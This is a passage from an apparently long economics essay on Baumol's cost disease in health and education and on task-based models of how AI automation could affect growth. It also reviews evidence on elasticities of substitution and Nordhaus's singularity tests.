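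Private education provides a weaker test. Bates and Santerre estimated the effect of a version of the Baumol variable on private education costs, again using the 50 states from 1980 to 2009. An ordinary regression showed no effect. They suspected that education costs also affected the variable, since pay in private schools and colleges is part of average pay. They therefore used the previous year's rise in house prices to predict the Baumol variable in each state, and estimated how education costs responded to the predicted part. This time the effect was positive and statistically significant, and it remained so when they controlled for unemployment, poverty, union coverage and other factors.

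This method requires house prices to affect education costs only through the Baumol variable. Bates and Santerre chose house prices because employers have to pay more where living is expensive, but schools are employers too, so house prices can affect their costs directly. They also measured unit cost by average pay in private education, reasoning that productivity is constant in Baumol's model. The regression therefore shows that pay in private education follows local labour markets, which supports one link in Baumol's argument. It cannot show whether teaching has become more productive, because the cost measure assumes constant productivity.

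They could not do the same for public schools because the official accounts combine all public services. Manabu Nose studied public education spending separately in *Estimation of Drivers of Public Education Expenditure* (2017). Researchers who later studied government budgets count his paper as evidence that the cost disease affects education.

For colleges, the main rival theory comes from the economist Howard Bowen, no relation to Baumol's co-author. In 1980 he argued that colleges pursue excellence and prestige and could usefully spend unlimited amounts on both, so each raises as much money as it can and spends it all. In this account, revenue determines costs, so a large donation or a bigger student loan programme makes college more expensive to run even if teachers' pay stays the same.

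Archibald and Feldman (2008), in *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs*, tested the two theories by comparing colleges with other services that rely on highly educated workers, such as dentistry. Dentists do not compete for donations or a place in the university rankings, so if Bowen were right, college costs should have risen differently from the cost of dentistry. College costs followed much the same path as those of the other services, and Archibald and Feldman concluded that causes common to all of them were mainly responsible for the increases.

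One of those common causes is the pay of American graduates, which rose faster than other pay after about 1980 and raised costs wherever graduates do most of the work. This is not the cost disease in its pure form, because it would have happened even if productivity had grown equally fast in every industry. The comparison also can't rule out institutional causes that the professions share, such as licensing for dentists and accreditation for colleges.

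Long-run evidence is less favourable to Baumol. Kimball and Luke (2018), in *Historical Dimensions of the "Cost Disease" in US Higher Education*, followed American colleges from the 1870s to the 2010s and found little support for the theory. This is a demanding test, because productivity in the rest of the economy rose through most of that period, so the cost disease should have been raising college costs throughout. The results are also difficult to interpret, because a college of the 1870s and a modern research university do such different things that their costs per student are hard to compare.

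Helland and Tabarrok defended the Baumol effect as the best explanation for rising costs in both health care and education. They argued against administrative bloat as the cause because spending on administrators had not grown enough relative to spending on teaching, and against regulation because prices had not risen faster in the industries where federal regulation had grown most. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, had earlier objected that the pay of teachers, professors and doctors had grown no faster than average. When Alexander raised doubts about Helland and Tabarrok's book, Tabarrok replied by comparing the Baumol effect to a slowly rising sea level beneath the tides. Alexander wrote in *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019) that this answer disappointed him.

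The objection about pay is less damaging than it sounds, because Baumol never assumed that teachers' pay would rise faster than other workers' pay. But where the cost of educating a child has risen much faster than teachers' salaries, those salaries cannot fully explain the increase, however slowly productivity in teaching grows.

### How much of the rise is Baumol's, and why productivity is slow

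None of the regression coefficients measures the cost disease's share of the rise in health spending. Even Colombier's 15% to 40% is a fraction of the effect that a complete cost disease would have. The table gives a better idea of the share by comparing a rough calculation of the cost disease's effect with the gap of 2.0 percentage points a year between the growth of health spending and GDP. The calculation assumes that the quantity of care would grow in line with GDP if its relative price stayed the same, that productivity in the whole economy grows by 1.5% a year, and that each 1% rise in the relative price of care raises spending by 0.9%.

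| Productivity growth in health care | Yearly rise in relative price | Contribution to the gap, percentage points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 | 63% |
| 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.6 | 32% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Baumol's mechanism accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap in the first row, which uses the national accounts' figure for hospitals and nursing homes. It accounts for none of the gap in the last row, which uses the outcome-based estimate for elderly Americans. All three rows have the same total spending but divide it differently between higher prices for the same care and better care. The middle row is a compromise with no evidence of its own, but a share of about a third seems more believable to me than either extreme.

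Comparing costs with pay suggests that the cost disease plays a larger role in education. Pay rising in line with productivity could account for most of the increase in costs at private colleges and a little over half at private schools. These shares are upper limits, because they assume that teaching has not improved at all.

Baumol thought the handicraft nature of medicine was a more fundamental cause of rising costs than ageing, new treatments or pressure from patients. If he was right, reforms to insurance or hospital management lower costs once but don't stop them from rising afterwards. Variation between illnesses suggests that the handicraft nature of medicine isn't the whole explanation. Doctors examine heart patients as individually as patients with bad backs, yet results have improved much more for heart patients. Drugs and devices can evidently raise the output of a personal service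 without replacing the person who provides it.

The organisation of health care also affects its productivity. Haver Analytics notes that productivity in British health care is still below its pre-pandemic level, despite larger budgets. Medical knowledge has not declined since 2019, so the more likely reasons are shortages of staff, beds and diagnostic equipment, which leave highly paid workers waiting for one another. The way hospitals are paid can also hold back productivity over longer periods, because a hospital that earns a fee for each procedure has little reason to adopt a treatment that makes the procedure unnecessary.

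The technological explanation is stronger for long-term care and young children's schooling, where much of what families want is an attentive adult. It is harder to judge for universities. Recorded lectures have been available for decades at almost no cost per student, yet most students still pay to attend a college. They may learn better with a teacher in the room, or they may need the degree, which only an accredited college can award. If they need the degree, a change in how employers and governments recognise qualifications could raise productivity in higher education without any advance in teaching.

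## Why automating only some tasks may not produce explosive growth

Most activities combine work that improves quickly with work that hardly improves. A hospital, for example, both analyses blood samples and washes patients. Economists who study automation therefore divide production into tasks instead of sectors. In a task model, output requires many different tasks, each done by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

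### Zeira's model, where σ is one

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the first task model to a 1961 paper by David Champernowne. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, used the idea in a theory of growth. In Zeira's model, new technologies save labour but need more capital, so firms adopt them only where wages are high enough to make machines cheaper than workers. People in the remaining tasks then have more capital to work with, which raises their wages and makes further automation worthwhile.

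*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives a simple version of the model, in which σ is one:

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by their importance. If A grows at the rate g and the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, output per worker grows in the long run at

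growth = g/(1 − α)

Ngai and Pissarides obtained an expression of the same form, but in Zeira's model α rises as firms automate. Higher output allows more investment in machines, which raises output again, and this feedback is stronger when machines do more of the work. If g is 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the work, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine-tenths. It reaches the explosive rate of 30% when people still do one-thirtieth of the work. When σ is one, more automation always means faster growth, and explosive growth doesn't require full automation.

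Under the 1998 model, two centuries of automation should have kept raising both growth and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Nakamura and Zeira count the model's prediction that labour's share falls to zero as a shortcoming.

As a remedy, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people keep inventing new tasks for themselves as machines take over old ones. But Nakamura and Zeira found that firms would adopt every new task only if σ were above one. When σ is below one, a new task that production requires is an extra burden. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) therefore keeps the list of tasks fixed and treats inventions as new ways of doing them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided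 tractor.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

The other remedy is to set σ below one, as Aghion and colleagues did. Every task then becomes a potential weak link, which output cannot do without and which abundance elsewhere cannot replace. They assumed that machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest, with capital and labour spread evenly over their respective tasks. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Output is

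Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one. A negative power makes large quantities count for little. As capital becomes plentiful, the first term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, and output comes to depend on the second term, which contains labour.

The equation is simplest at σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1. With A set to one, it becomes

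Y = 1/(β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

The table applies it to an economy with 100 workers.

| | Share of tasks automated | Machines | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 200 | 267 | 33% |
| Twice as many machines | 50% | 400 | 320 | 20% |
| More tasks automated | 60% | 200 | 294 | 53% |
| Both changes | 60% | 400 | 400 | 36% |

Doubling the number of machines raises output by 20%. Even an unlimited number would raise it by only 50%, because workers must still do half the tasks. As machines become plentiful, capital's share of income falls, because their price drops by more than their quantity rises. Spending shifts from machines to labour, just as it shifts from the progressive sector to the stagnant one in Baumol's account.

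Automating more tasks, by contrast, raises capital's share. When automation rises from 50% to 60% of tasks, the same 100 workers are spread over fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets a quarter more labour. The same 200 machines are spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets a sixth less capital. Automation therefore works like an improvement in labour combined with a loss of capital. Aghion and colleagues describe a race between automation, which raises capital's share, and the falling price of what machines produce, which lowers it. In the last row of the table, the two effects nearly cancel.

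Automation can produce steady growth even as people run out of tasks. Suppose that each year firms automate a constant fraction m of the tasks that people still do, and that nothing else improves. Output growth then settles at m/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2%. Starting from no automation, people would still do 37% of the tasks after a century and 5% after three centuries. Yet in a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income levelled off at about one-third. Workers kept the other two-thirds while doing an ever smaller share of the tasks, because those tasks remained essential and expensive.

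So automation can continue for centuries without raising the growth rate, which Zeira's model could not explain. But this depends on how quickly firms automate. If they automate too quickly for investment to keep up, capital becomes the scarce input and its share of income rises towards 100%. In another simulation, general technology improved by 2% a year and firms automated just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Growth then accelerated for as long as automation continued. Aghion and colleagues said that economists do not know enough about how automation happens to tell which pattern to expect. Steady growth in the past is therefore consistent with weak links, but it does not guarantee steady growth later.

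### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti extended the model by letting people and machines improve at different rates in each task. They then asked how much richer the economy would become if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. Let s be the share of total costs that these tasks account for today. Output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

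The formula follows from the output equation. Each group of tasks contributes a term to the bracket, and in competitive markets the term's share of the bracket equals the group's share of costs, s. When a group of tasks becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero and the bracket shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising 1 − s to the power 1/ρ gives the factor above.

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, making everything that software now does infinitely productive would raise output by 2%. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise by only 0.9%. These estimates cover only the work that software already does. If better software also took over part of the work of accountants or engineers, the affected share of GDP would be larger.

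Jones and Tonetti's bolder example is cognitive work, which is anything a person could do remotely with a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assumed that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19% (they give 18%). The result is very sensitive to σ. Output would rise by 50% at σ = 0.5, more than triple at σ = 0.75, and have no limit at σ = 1.

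### When the displaced workers move

Jones and Tonetti derived the formula "assuming no other changes", so the quantities of labour and capital in the other tasks stay the same. Under this assumption, if AI took over all cognitive work, a third of the economy's inputs, by value, would be idle. But over time, many of the displaced workers would look for other work, as American factory workers did when they moved into services.

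Suppose that, in the same equation, cognitive labour, manual labour and a fixed stock of capital such as buildings and equipment each account for a third of costs. If pay is equal, there are as many cognitive workers as manual ones, so the manual workforce doubles when AI displaces the cognitive workers and all of them take up manual work. At σ = 0.3, output then rises by about 48%, compared with 19% if none of them did. The fixed capital is now the main constraint. If firms could expand it without limit too, output would be 3.2 times its original level.

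Whether displaced workers move to other tasks matters much more when machines take over nearly everything. Suppose people do all the tasks, each equally important, and machines then start doing 95% of them in unlimited quantity. If the displaced workers stay idle, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use this expression for the gain from automating 95% of tasks. But if the displaced workers all move to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour, and output rises by a factor of 20^(1/(1 − σ)), or about 72. The pieces needed for this second result appear elsewhere in their paper, in a formula for how automation concentrates labour on fewer tasks.

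The next table gives the highest possible output as a multiple of the starting level.

| Tasks that machines make unlimited | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

At σ = 0, the figure for 95% would be 20 if workers moved, which is Baumol's ceiling of one divided by the stagnant sector's starting share. If they stayed idle, the figure would be one, so the economy would gain nothing.

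The larger figures assume that anyone can do any job equally well. A displaced accountant may make a poor electrician, and retraining takes years, so the true gain would lie between the two columns and probably rise over time. Most of the possible gain comes only after most tasks have been automated. At σ = 0.3, automating the first half of the tasks less than triples output, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

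A ceiling on output does not limit how fast the economy approaches it. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output by 72 in a little over 16 years. If the same increase took a century, growth would average 4.4% a year. In this model, partial automation therefore rules out endless explosive growth, but it allows an explosive period if machines take over enough tasks quickly enough and workers move to the remaining ones.

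### Three long-run cases

What happens after such a period depends on whether people keep any tasks for good. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases.

| | Capital's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| People always do some fixed share of tasks | Falls to zero | Slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Can settle at a constant level | Steady or explosive |
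| Machines eventually do every task | Rises to 100% | Explosive |

In the first case, the economy ends up with both the cost disease and the growth disease. Workers receive almost all the income, although machines do most of the tasks. Growth depends on how quickly people get better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at 0.5% a year, based on their own judgement. They suggest that people may still be rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and looking after confused dementia patients at night for several decades.

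In the second case, growth can be steady or explosive, and Jones and Tonetti constructed examples of both. In the version they studied most closely, capital's share settles at about 36%, and growth depends on feedback through research. Extra output funds more research, which improves machines and speeds up automation. If this feedback is weak, growth settles at a constant rate, but if it is strong, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

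In the third case, labour no longer limits production, because firms can always build more machines to do the work. The growth rate then depends on how productive the machines are. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year, firms invest a fifth of output, 5% of the machines wear out each year, and technology improves by 1% a year. In Aghion and colleagues' version of full automation, growth would begin at 4% a year and take about 145 years to reach 30%. If the same $100 of machines produced $170 a year, growth would be 30% from the start. Full automation therefore leads quickly to explosive growth only if machines pay for themselves quickly or improve fast.

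Weak links can also remain when no people are involved. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants improved only modestly and physical law limits how much more they can improve. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts that such limits on energy will constrain growth, but expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030. σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy holds back everything else, so the post goes too far in arguing that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. But the kind of weak link does matter, since investment can add power stations much faster than it can add workers.

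Bayesian Investor also doubts that every human task on Jones and Tonetti's list is essential to growth. A company can build robots and rockets without automating dementia care or professional sport. This is a good objection to treating those activities as inputs that all production needs, but they could still slow growth as consumer services. If households came to spend most of their income on human care, real GDP would grow roughly as fast as the supply of care, even if the output of machines grew explosively. Capital goods and consumption can grow at different rates, as they do in Ngai and Pissarides's model.

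Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming that a new idea raises productivity in all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Their incentive to do so grows as bottlenecks take a larger share of spending, so a task that now looks impossible to automate may attract enormous research effort later. Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, whose number would grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would raise the limit on growth only if they could do the bottleneck tasks themselves.

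Coey also objects to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that better computers don't make people any better at tasks that only people do. If AI helped people with those tasks, as drugs and devices have helped heart specialists, productivity in them could grow by more than 0.5% a year, and economic growth in the first case would settle at a higher rate.

### Bottlenecks in research

Research is the most likely way for AI to remove weak links elsewhere, but it also consists of tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applied the argument to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Wages account for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other OECD countries, and equipment, buildings and materials make up the rest. Jones set σ at 0.5 in most of his examples, in line with an earlier study of scientific and inventive teams.

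If everything in the non-labour third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. This is more than the factor of 1.5 from Jones and Tonetti's formula, because the laboratory spends the money it saves on the tasks that remain. But AI cannot replace microscopes, telescopes or particle accelerators. If it could do only half of the non-labour tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

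Much larger gains require AI to take over the work of the researchers themselves. The table assumes infinitely productive machines in every automated task.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. However intelligent AI is, a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless it takes over slightly more than half of human tasks. If it automates 60% of them, a tenfold speed-up would require machines about 100 times as productive as today's. If it automates 80%, they would need to be about ten times as productive.

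Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains from AI in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and smaller gains where experiments take up much of the work, as in drug development. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that AI's help also varies within projects. For example, it is strong in designing molecules and subtler in choosing questions. Benjamin Jones assumes fixed wages, which is reasonable for a single laboratory. But if every laboratory tried to hire more people for the remaining tasks at once, researchers' pay would rise and the gains would be smaller.

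Even a large speed-up in the growth of ideas may not last. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort makes it grow only one-eighth as fast. A tenfold speed-up would therefore disappear once the stock of ideas reached 2.15 times its original size. The benefit would still be large. In the version of their model based on the whole private business sector, that many ideas would make machines about 24 times as productive at each automated task, though people's productivity would rise by less than half.

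Continuing automation has a more lasting effect, because researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year is equivalent to increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year. If the number of human researchers also grows by 1% a year, the assumption about ideas in the previous paragraph implies that this automation triples the growth rate of the stock of ideas, from 0.33% to 1% a year, which is still far from explosive.

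Aghion and colleagues found that output could become infinite in a finite time if research were fully automated and discoveries did not become too much harder to make. They compare research to fishing in a pond, where better fishermen do not add more fish.

Faster research can also weaken the incentive to do it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that profit from an invention until a rival replaces it. Under some conditions, the first stages of automation encourage firms to attempt more radical inventions. Beyond a certain point, rivals innovate so quickly that risky projects no longer have time to pay off, and firms turn to smaller improvements. The model sets σ between research tasks to one, so this shift comes from competition rather than a weak link. Total growth in knowledge may still rise, because the smaller improvements arrive more often.

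Benjamin Jones adds that an economy faces two bottlenecks. Slow tasks hold back research within each field, and the fields where research advances slowly hold back the economy, as in Baumol's original argument. A hundredfold speed-up in software research would do little for growth if construction and care kept improving at their old pace. But he also notes that AI could matter a great deal without causing explosive growth. At 1.8% annual growth, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years, and at 2.6% they rise nearly 50-fold.

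## How easily one task or good can replace another

Every ceiling in the task models depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, being below one, and the ceiling's height is very sensitive to the exact value of σ. Economists have published thousands of estimates of elasticities of substitution, but very few measure substitution between tasks.

### Three elasticities

Baumol's growth disease depends on the elasticity of substitution between goods, which describes how readily consumers replace one good with another. The weak-link argument about AI depends on the elasticity between tasks. A third elasticity, between capital and labour, describes how far firms change their ratio of machines to workers when one becomes cheaper relative to the other.

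A firm can have a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labour even if its tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, give the example of a company that makes dance videos. It needs dancers to perform and code to turn the performance into a broadcast. Software tools might replace nearly all the programmers, but no amount of extra code can make up for missing dancers.

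A high elasticity also has different effects in consumption and in production. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) showed that if consumers readily switch to the goods that become cheaper, growth rises towards the rate of progress in the fast sector but not beyond it. He called this "Baumol's cost euphoria". If information capital, such as computers and software, readily replaces labour in production, growth has no upper limit, because firms can use the extra output to build more of that capital. In his example, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity (σ) is 1.25. Growth stays moderate for decades and becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

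### Capital and labour

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to 1, the value at which the ceiling on growth disappears. The paper attributes the high average to three problems. The first is publication bias. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers may discard estimates that are too low by chance while publishing others that are too high. Second, some studies compare countries, which differ in many ways besides wages and the cost of capital. Third, many studies leave out the condition that firms add capital until its return just covers its cost. Without these problems, the average would be 0.3.

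Other recent estimates are somewhat higher. Jones and Tonetti cite Oberfield and Raval, who built up an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 from the behaviour of individual American factories, and Young, who in 2025 found 0.4 to 0.5 using a production function that combines capital, labour and purchased inputs. Bontadini and colleagues obtained 0.54 from nine industries in the United States and eleven European countries, using average yearly changes in 1998–2007 and 2011–2019.

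Jones and Tonetti treat measured elasticities between machines and workers as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity between tasks were 0.3 and no task moved from people to machines, firms would use about 3% more machines per worker. But cheaper machines also lead firms to automate some tasks that people used to do, which might add another 2%. A researcher who sees only the total of 5% would report an elasticity of 0.5.

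This reasoning assumes that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. Bontadini and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. They note that without data on individual tasks, an estimate mixes substitution within tasks with substitution between them. If machines can replace people less easily within a task than one task can replace another, the capital–labour figure is no longer an upper bound.

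Even if the capital–labour elasticity is a valid upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, it leaves a wide range of possible values. If the capital–labour elasticity is 0.7, the elasticity between tasks could be anywhere below that, and if it is 0.3, the elasticity between tasks is probably below 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is a reasonable choice from this range, but nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly.

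### Other inputs and consumer goods

Software resembles AI more than capital in general does. Bontadini and colleagues found an elasticity of substitution of 0.39 between software and all other inputs. For information and communication technology (ICT) as a whole, including hardware, it was 0.82. When they divided inputs into ICT, other physical capital, other intangible capital such as designs and business methods, and labour, the elasticities between these groups were all between 0.38 and 0.89.

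The evidence is mixed. Nakano and Nishimura, in *The elastic origins of tail asymmetry*, estimated elasticities for 100 Japanese industries and found that, overall, inputs replaced one another more easily than they would at σ = 1. This may be because the estimates come from tables of what industries buy from each other. A manufacturer can often replace one purchased material with another, even if it can't replace its engineers with more material.

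Some models assume a high elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 between tasks, while *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses 2 for AI capital. Wages in its model still rise at first when AI improves, so an elasticity above one doesn't imply that workers lose. But the value of 2 is an assumption, not evidence about how easily AI replaces people.

How easily consumers replace one good with another depends on how broadly one defines the goods. For the United States, Duernecker and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.27 between goods and services and 1.03 between progressive and stagnant services. Nordhaus compared 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests a σ below one. The resulting drag on growth was only about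 0.1 percentage points a year.

By contrast, six categories related to information technology, such as telecommunications and internet services, together became steadily cheaper and took a growing share of spending. Yet Nordhaus found no consistent sign of a high elasticity within the group. Spending on a new product starts at zero, so its share must rise at first whatever the elasticity.

### What happened to computers

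The very large fall in the price of computers is a test of how easily they can replace other inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to about 3.0%, although firms now use far more computing power. If computers were easy substitutes for other inputs, their falling price should have raised their share.

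To help interpret the size of the decline, the table shows what the 4.3% share would have become if only the price of computing relative to other inputs had changed.

| Fall in the relative price since 2000 | Computers' share if σ were 0.3 | σ that would produce the actual 3.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.92 |

Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. At that rate, a 90% fall takes about three years. The two lower rows are probably closer to the truth than the first, although a computer that calculates twice as fast isn't necessarily twice as useful, and progress may have slowed.

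Computers' share of income is evidence that σ is below one, but it isn't enough to show that σ is 0.3. With a fixed set of uses and a σ of 0.3, that share would have almost vanished. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain why it didn't, since computers kept taking over new tasks and each one added to their income. If new tasks keep appearing, a value near 0.9 better predicts how spending on computers responds to their price. If they run out, that response will depend on the lower elasticity between existing tasks.

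### Whether AI has changed the trend

Income from software has changed differently from income from computers. Bontadini and colleagues tracked the shares of income going to several kinds of digital capital from 1987 to 2024. They found that the share going to software, including research on software and AI, had risen sharply since 2017. Most of that increase came in industries that produce software, while in other industries the share going to digital capital rose only modestly.

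Official statistics understate the use of AI in industries outside the software sector. A retailer that buys a server has invested in capital, but if it rents computing power or an AI model over the internet, statisticians usually record the payment as the purchase of a service. The income from the equipment appears in the provider's accounts. When Bontadini and colleagues counted cloud payments as capital income of the industries that made them, the share outside the software sector rose noticeably. Their adjustment includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. The same problem biases estimates of σ downwards in industries that use AI, though the bias largely cancels out in the economy as a whole.

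Software's rising share of income could mean that software readily replaces other inputs, that it has taken over more tasks, or that a few large producers earn high profits. The late 1990s are a reason for caution. Computers' share was rising then too, and an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, from those years alone would have been above one.

Bontadini and colleagues compared the prices of leading AI models released between March 2023 and March 2026, and estimated that the price of a given level of capability fell by 38.5% a year, with a margin of error from 14% to 56%. They put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025. Their income data end in 2024, so they miss much of this spending, and computers' share may have started to rise again. It will take several more years to see whether AI's share keeps growing as its price falls or peaks as computers' share did.

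### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus used his model to ask whether the American economy was already heading for a singularity, meaning unlimited growth. For this purpose, he defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital receives about 80% of income.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
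| σ between capital and labour above one | About one, with no clear difference from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Slower since 1970, and 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Slowly falling or flat since 1960 | Failed |
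| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Statisticians have missed rapid progress | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology | Failed |

The last test is whether computers have improved much more than the statistics show. If they had, the firms using them would seem to produce more from the same recorded inputs, so their measured productivity would grow faster.

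Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. In an online discussion of it titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader listed two further predictions, that capital should become very cheap and that wage growth should accelerate. But the price of capital other than computers had fallen only slowly, and wage growth had slowed. Another reader counted two of seven tests as passed.

Several of the data files that Nordhaus posted with the article date from 2014, so the tests provide little evidence about recent AI. Later estimates by Gechert and colleagues change the result of the first test from ambiguous to negative. Nordhaus also found signs that information capital replaced other inputs with an elasticity above one, but Bontadini and colleagues later estimated elasticities below one for both software and information technology as a whole.

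The evidence on the second test seems more favorable to the singularity than it was before. American productivity growth has picked up since 2017, and Bontadini and colleagues report that software accounts for roughly half of the improvement in output per hour. Software producers make up about 6% of the economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity growth. However, productivity growth is recovering from very low rates in the 2010s and is still far below 20% a year. The fifth test has become harder to judge because the income shares of software and computers have moved in opposite directions.

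The tests are reasonably good evidence that the economy was not close to a singularity in the mid-2010s. The dates around 2100 are much weaker evidence, because they assume that capital's share will keep rising at its recent pace. If AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did, capital's share could rise much more quickly, even when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is well below one.

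### Redesigned processes and new goods

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, come from modest price changes over a few years, while AI could make some work nearly free. In the second period that Bontadini and colleagues studied, the price of information technology fell by only 0.6% a year. When they used the results to simulate a fall of 10% a year, the technology's share of income dropped to zero within 30 years and labour's share rose. With a constant σ between zero and one, the technology's share would shrink but never reach zero. The simulation therefore shows which way income shares might move, but does not reliably predict how far.

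Firms also reorganise production as well as replacing one input with another. An online retailer, for example, does away with the shop instead of replacing each shop assistant with a machine. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1990 that a factory adopting flexible machinery must reorganise its jobs, suppliers, information and pay at the same time. This takes years and costs money, so firms may respond much more to a lasting fall in prices than short-run estimates suggest. Bontadini and colleagues accept that their estimates can't capture a change in how firms combine tasks, and that such a change could raise the elasticities above one.

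Consumers can similarly change their habits, as many music lovers did when they started listening to recordings. An estimate of how easily consumers would replace concerts with other goods, based on small changes in ticket prices before the gramophone, would have missed this change.

Jones and Tonetti's fixed list of tasks provides a reply to the point about firms. Selling groceries online can greatly raise productivity, but someone or something must still pack the order and deliver it. A better procedure raises output at a task without making that task less necessary, so redesign can make people much richer while σ stays low.

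The longer records also cover substantial changes in how firms work and what consumers can buy. Firms have had decades to reorganise around cheap computing, yet computers' share of income is lower than it was in 2000. American consumers gained television, air travel and the internet between 1929 and 2012, yet spending drifted slightly towards the categories whose relative prices rose. These records make a long-run elasticity of substitution (σ) above one unlikely for broad categories of tasks and goods, but they are less useful for deciding whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

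Past reorganisations of work are a poor guide to how much work will remain for people, because they left packing, driving, management and many other tasks that machines could not do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which production generates data, data allow machines to take over more tasks, and firms invest part of the output in more machines. In this model, data and investment together make output infinite in finite time, though neither alone produces unlimited growth. The result does not require Nordhaus's assumption that capital and labour are easy substitutes. A low elasticity of substitution (σ) makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it does not prevent machines from learning to do them.

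## What past automation implies about the speed of future growth

A low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) limits how much AI can add to output while people still do some of the work, but we can't infer from it how long machines will take to learn the rest. To investigate this, Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation had contributed to American growth since 1950, then simulated the same process into the future. Their numbers have changed from draft to draft. Unless another version is named, the figures below come from version 0.4 of 29 March 2026, which they call preliminary.

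### Counting automated tasks

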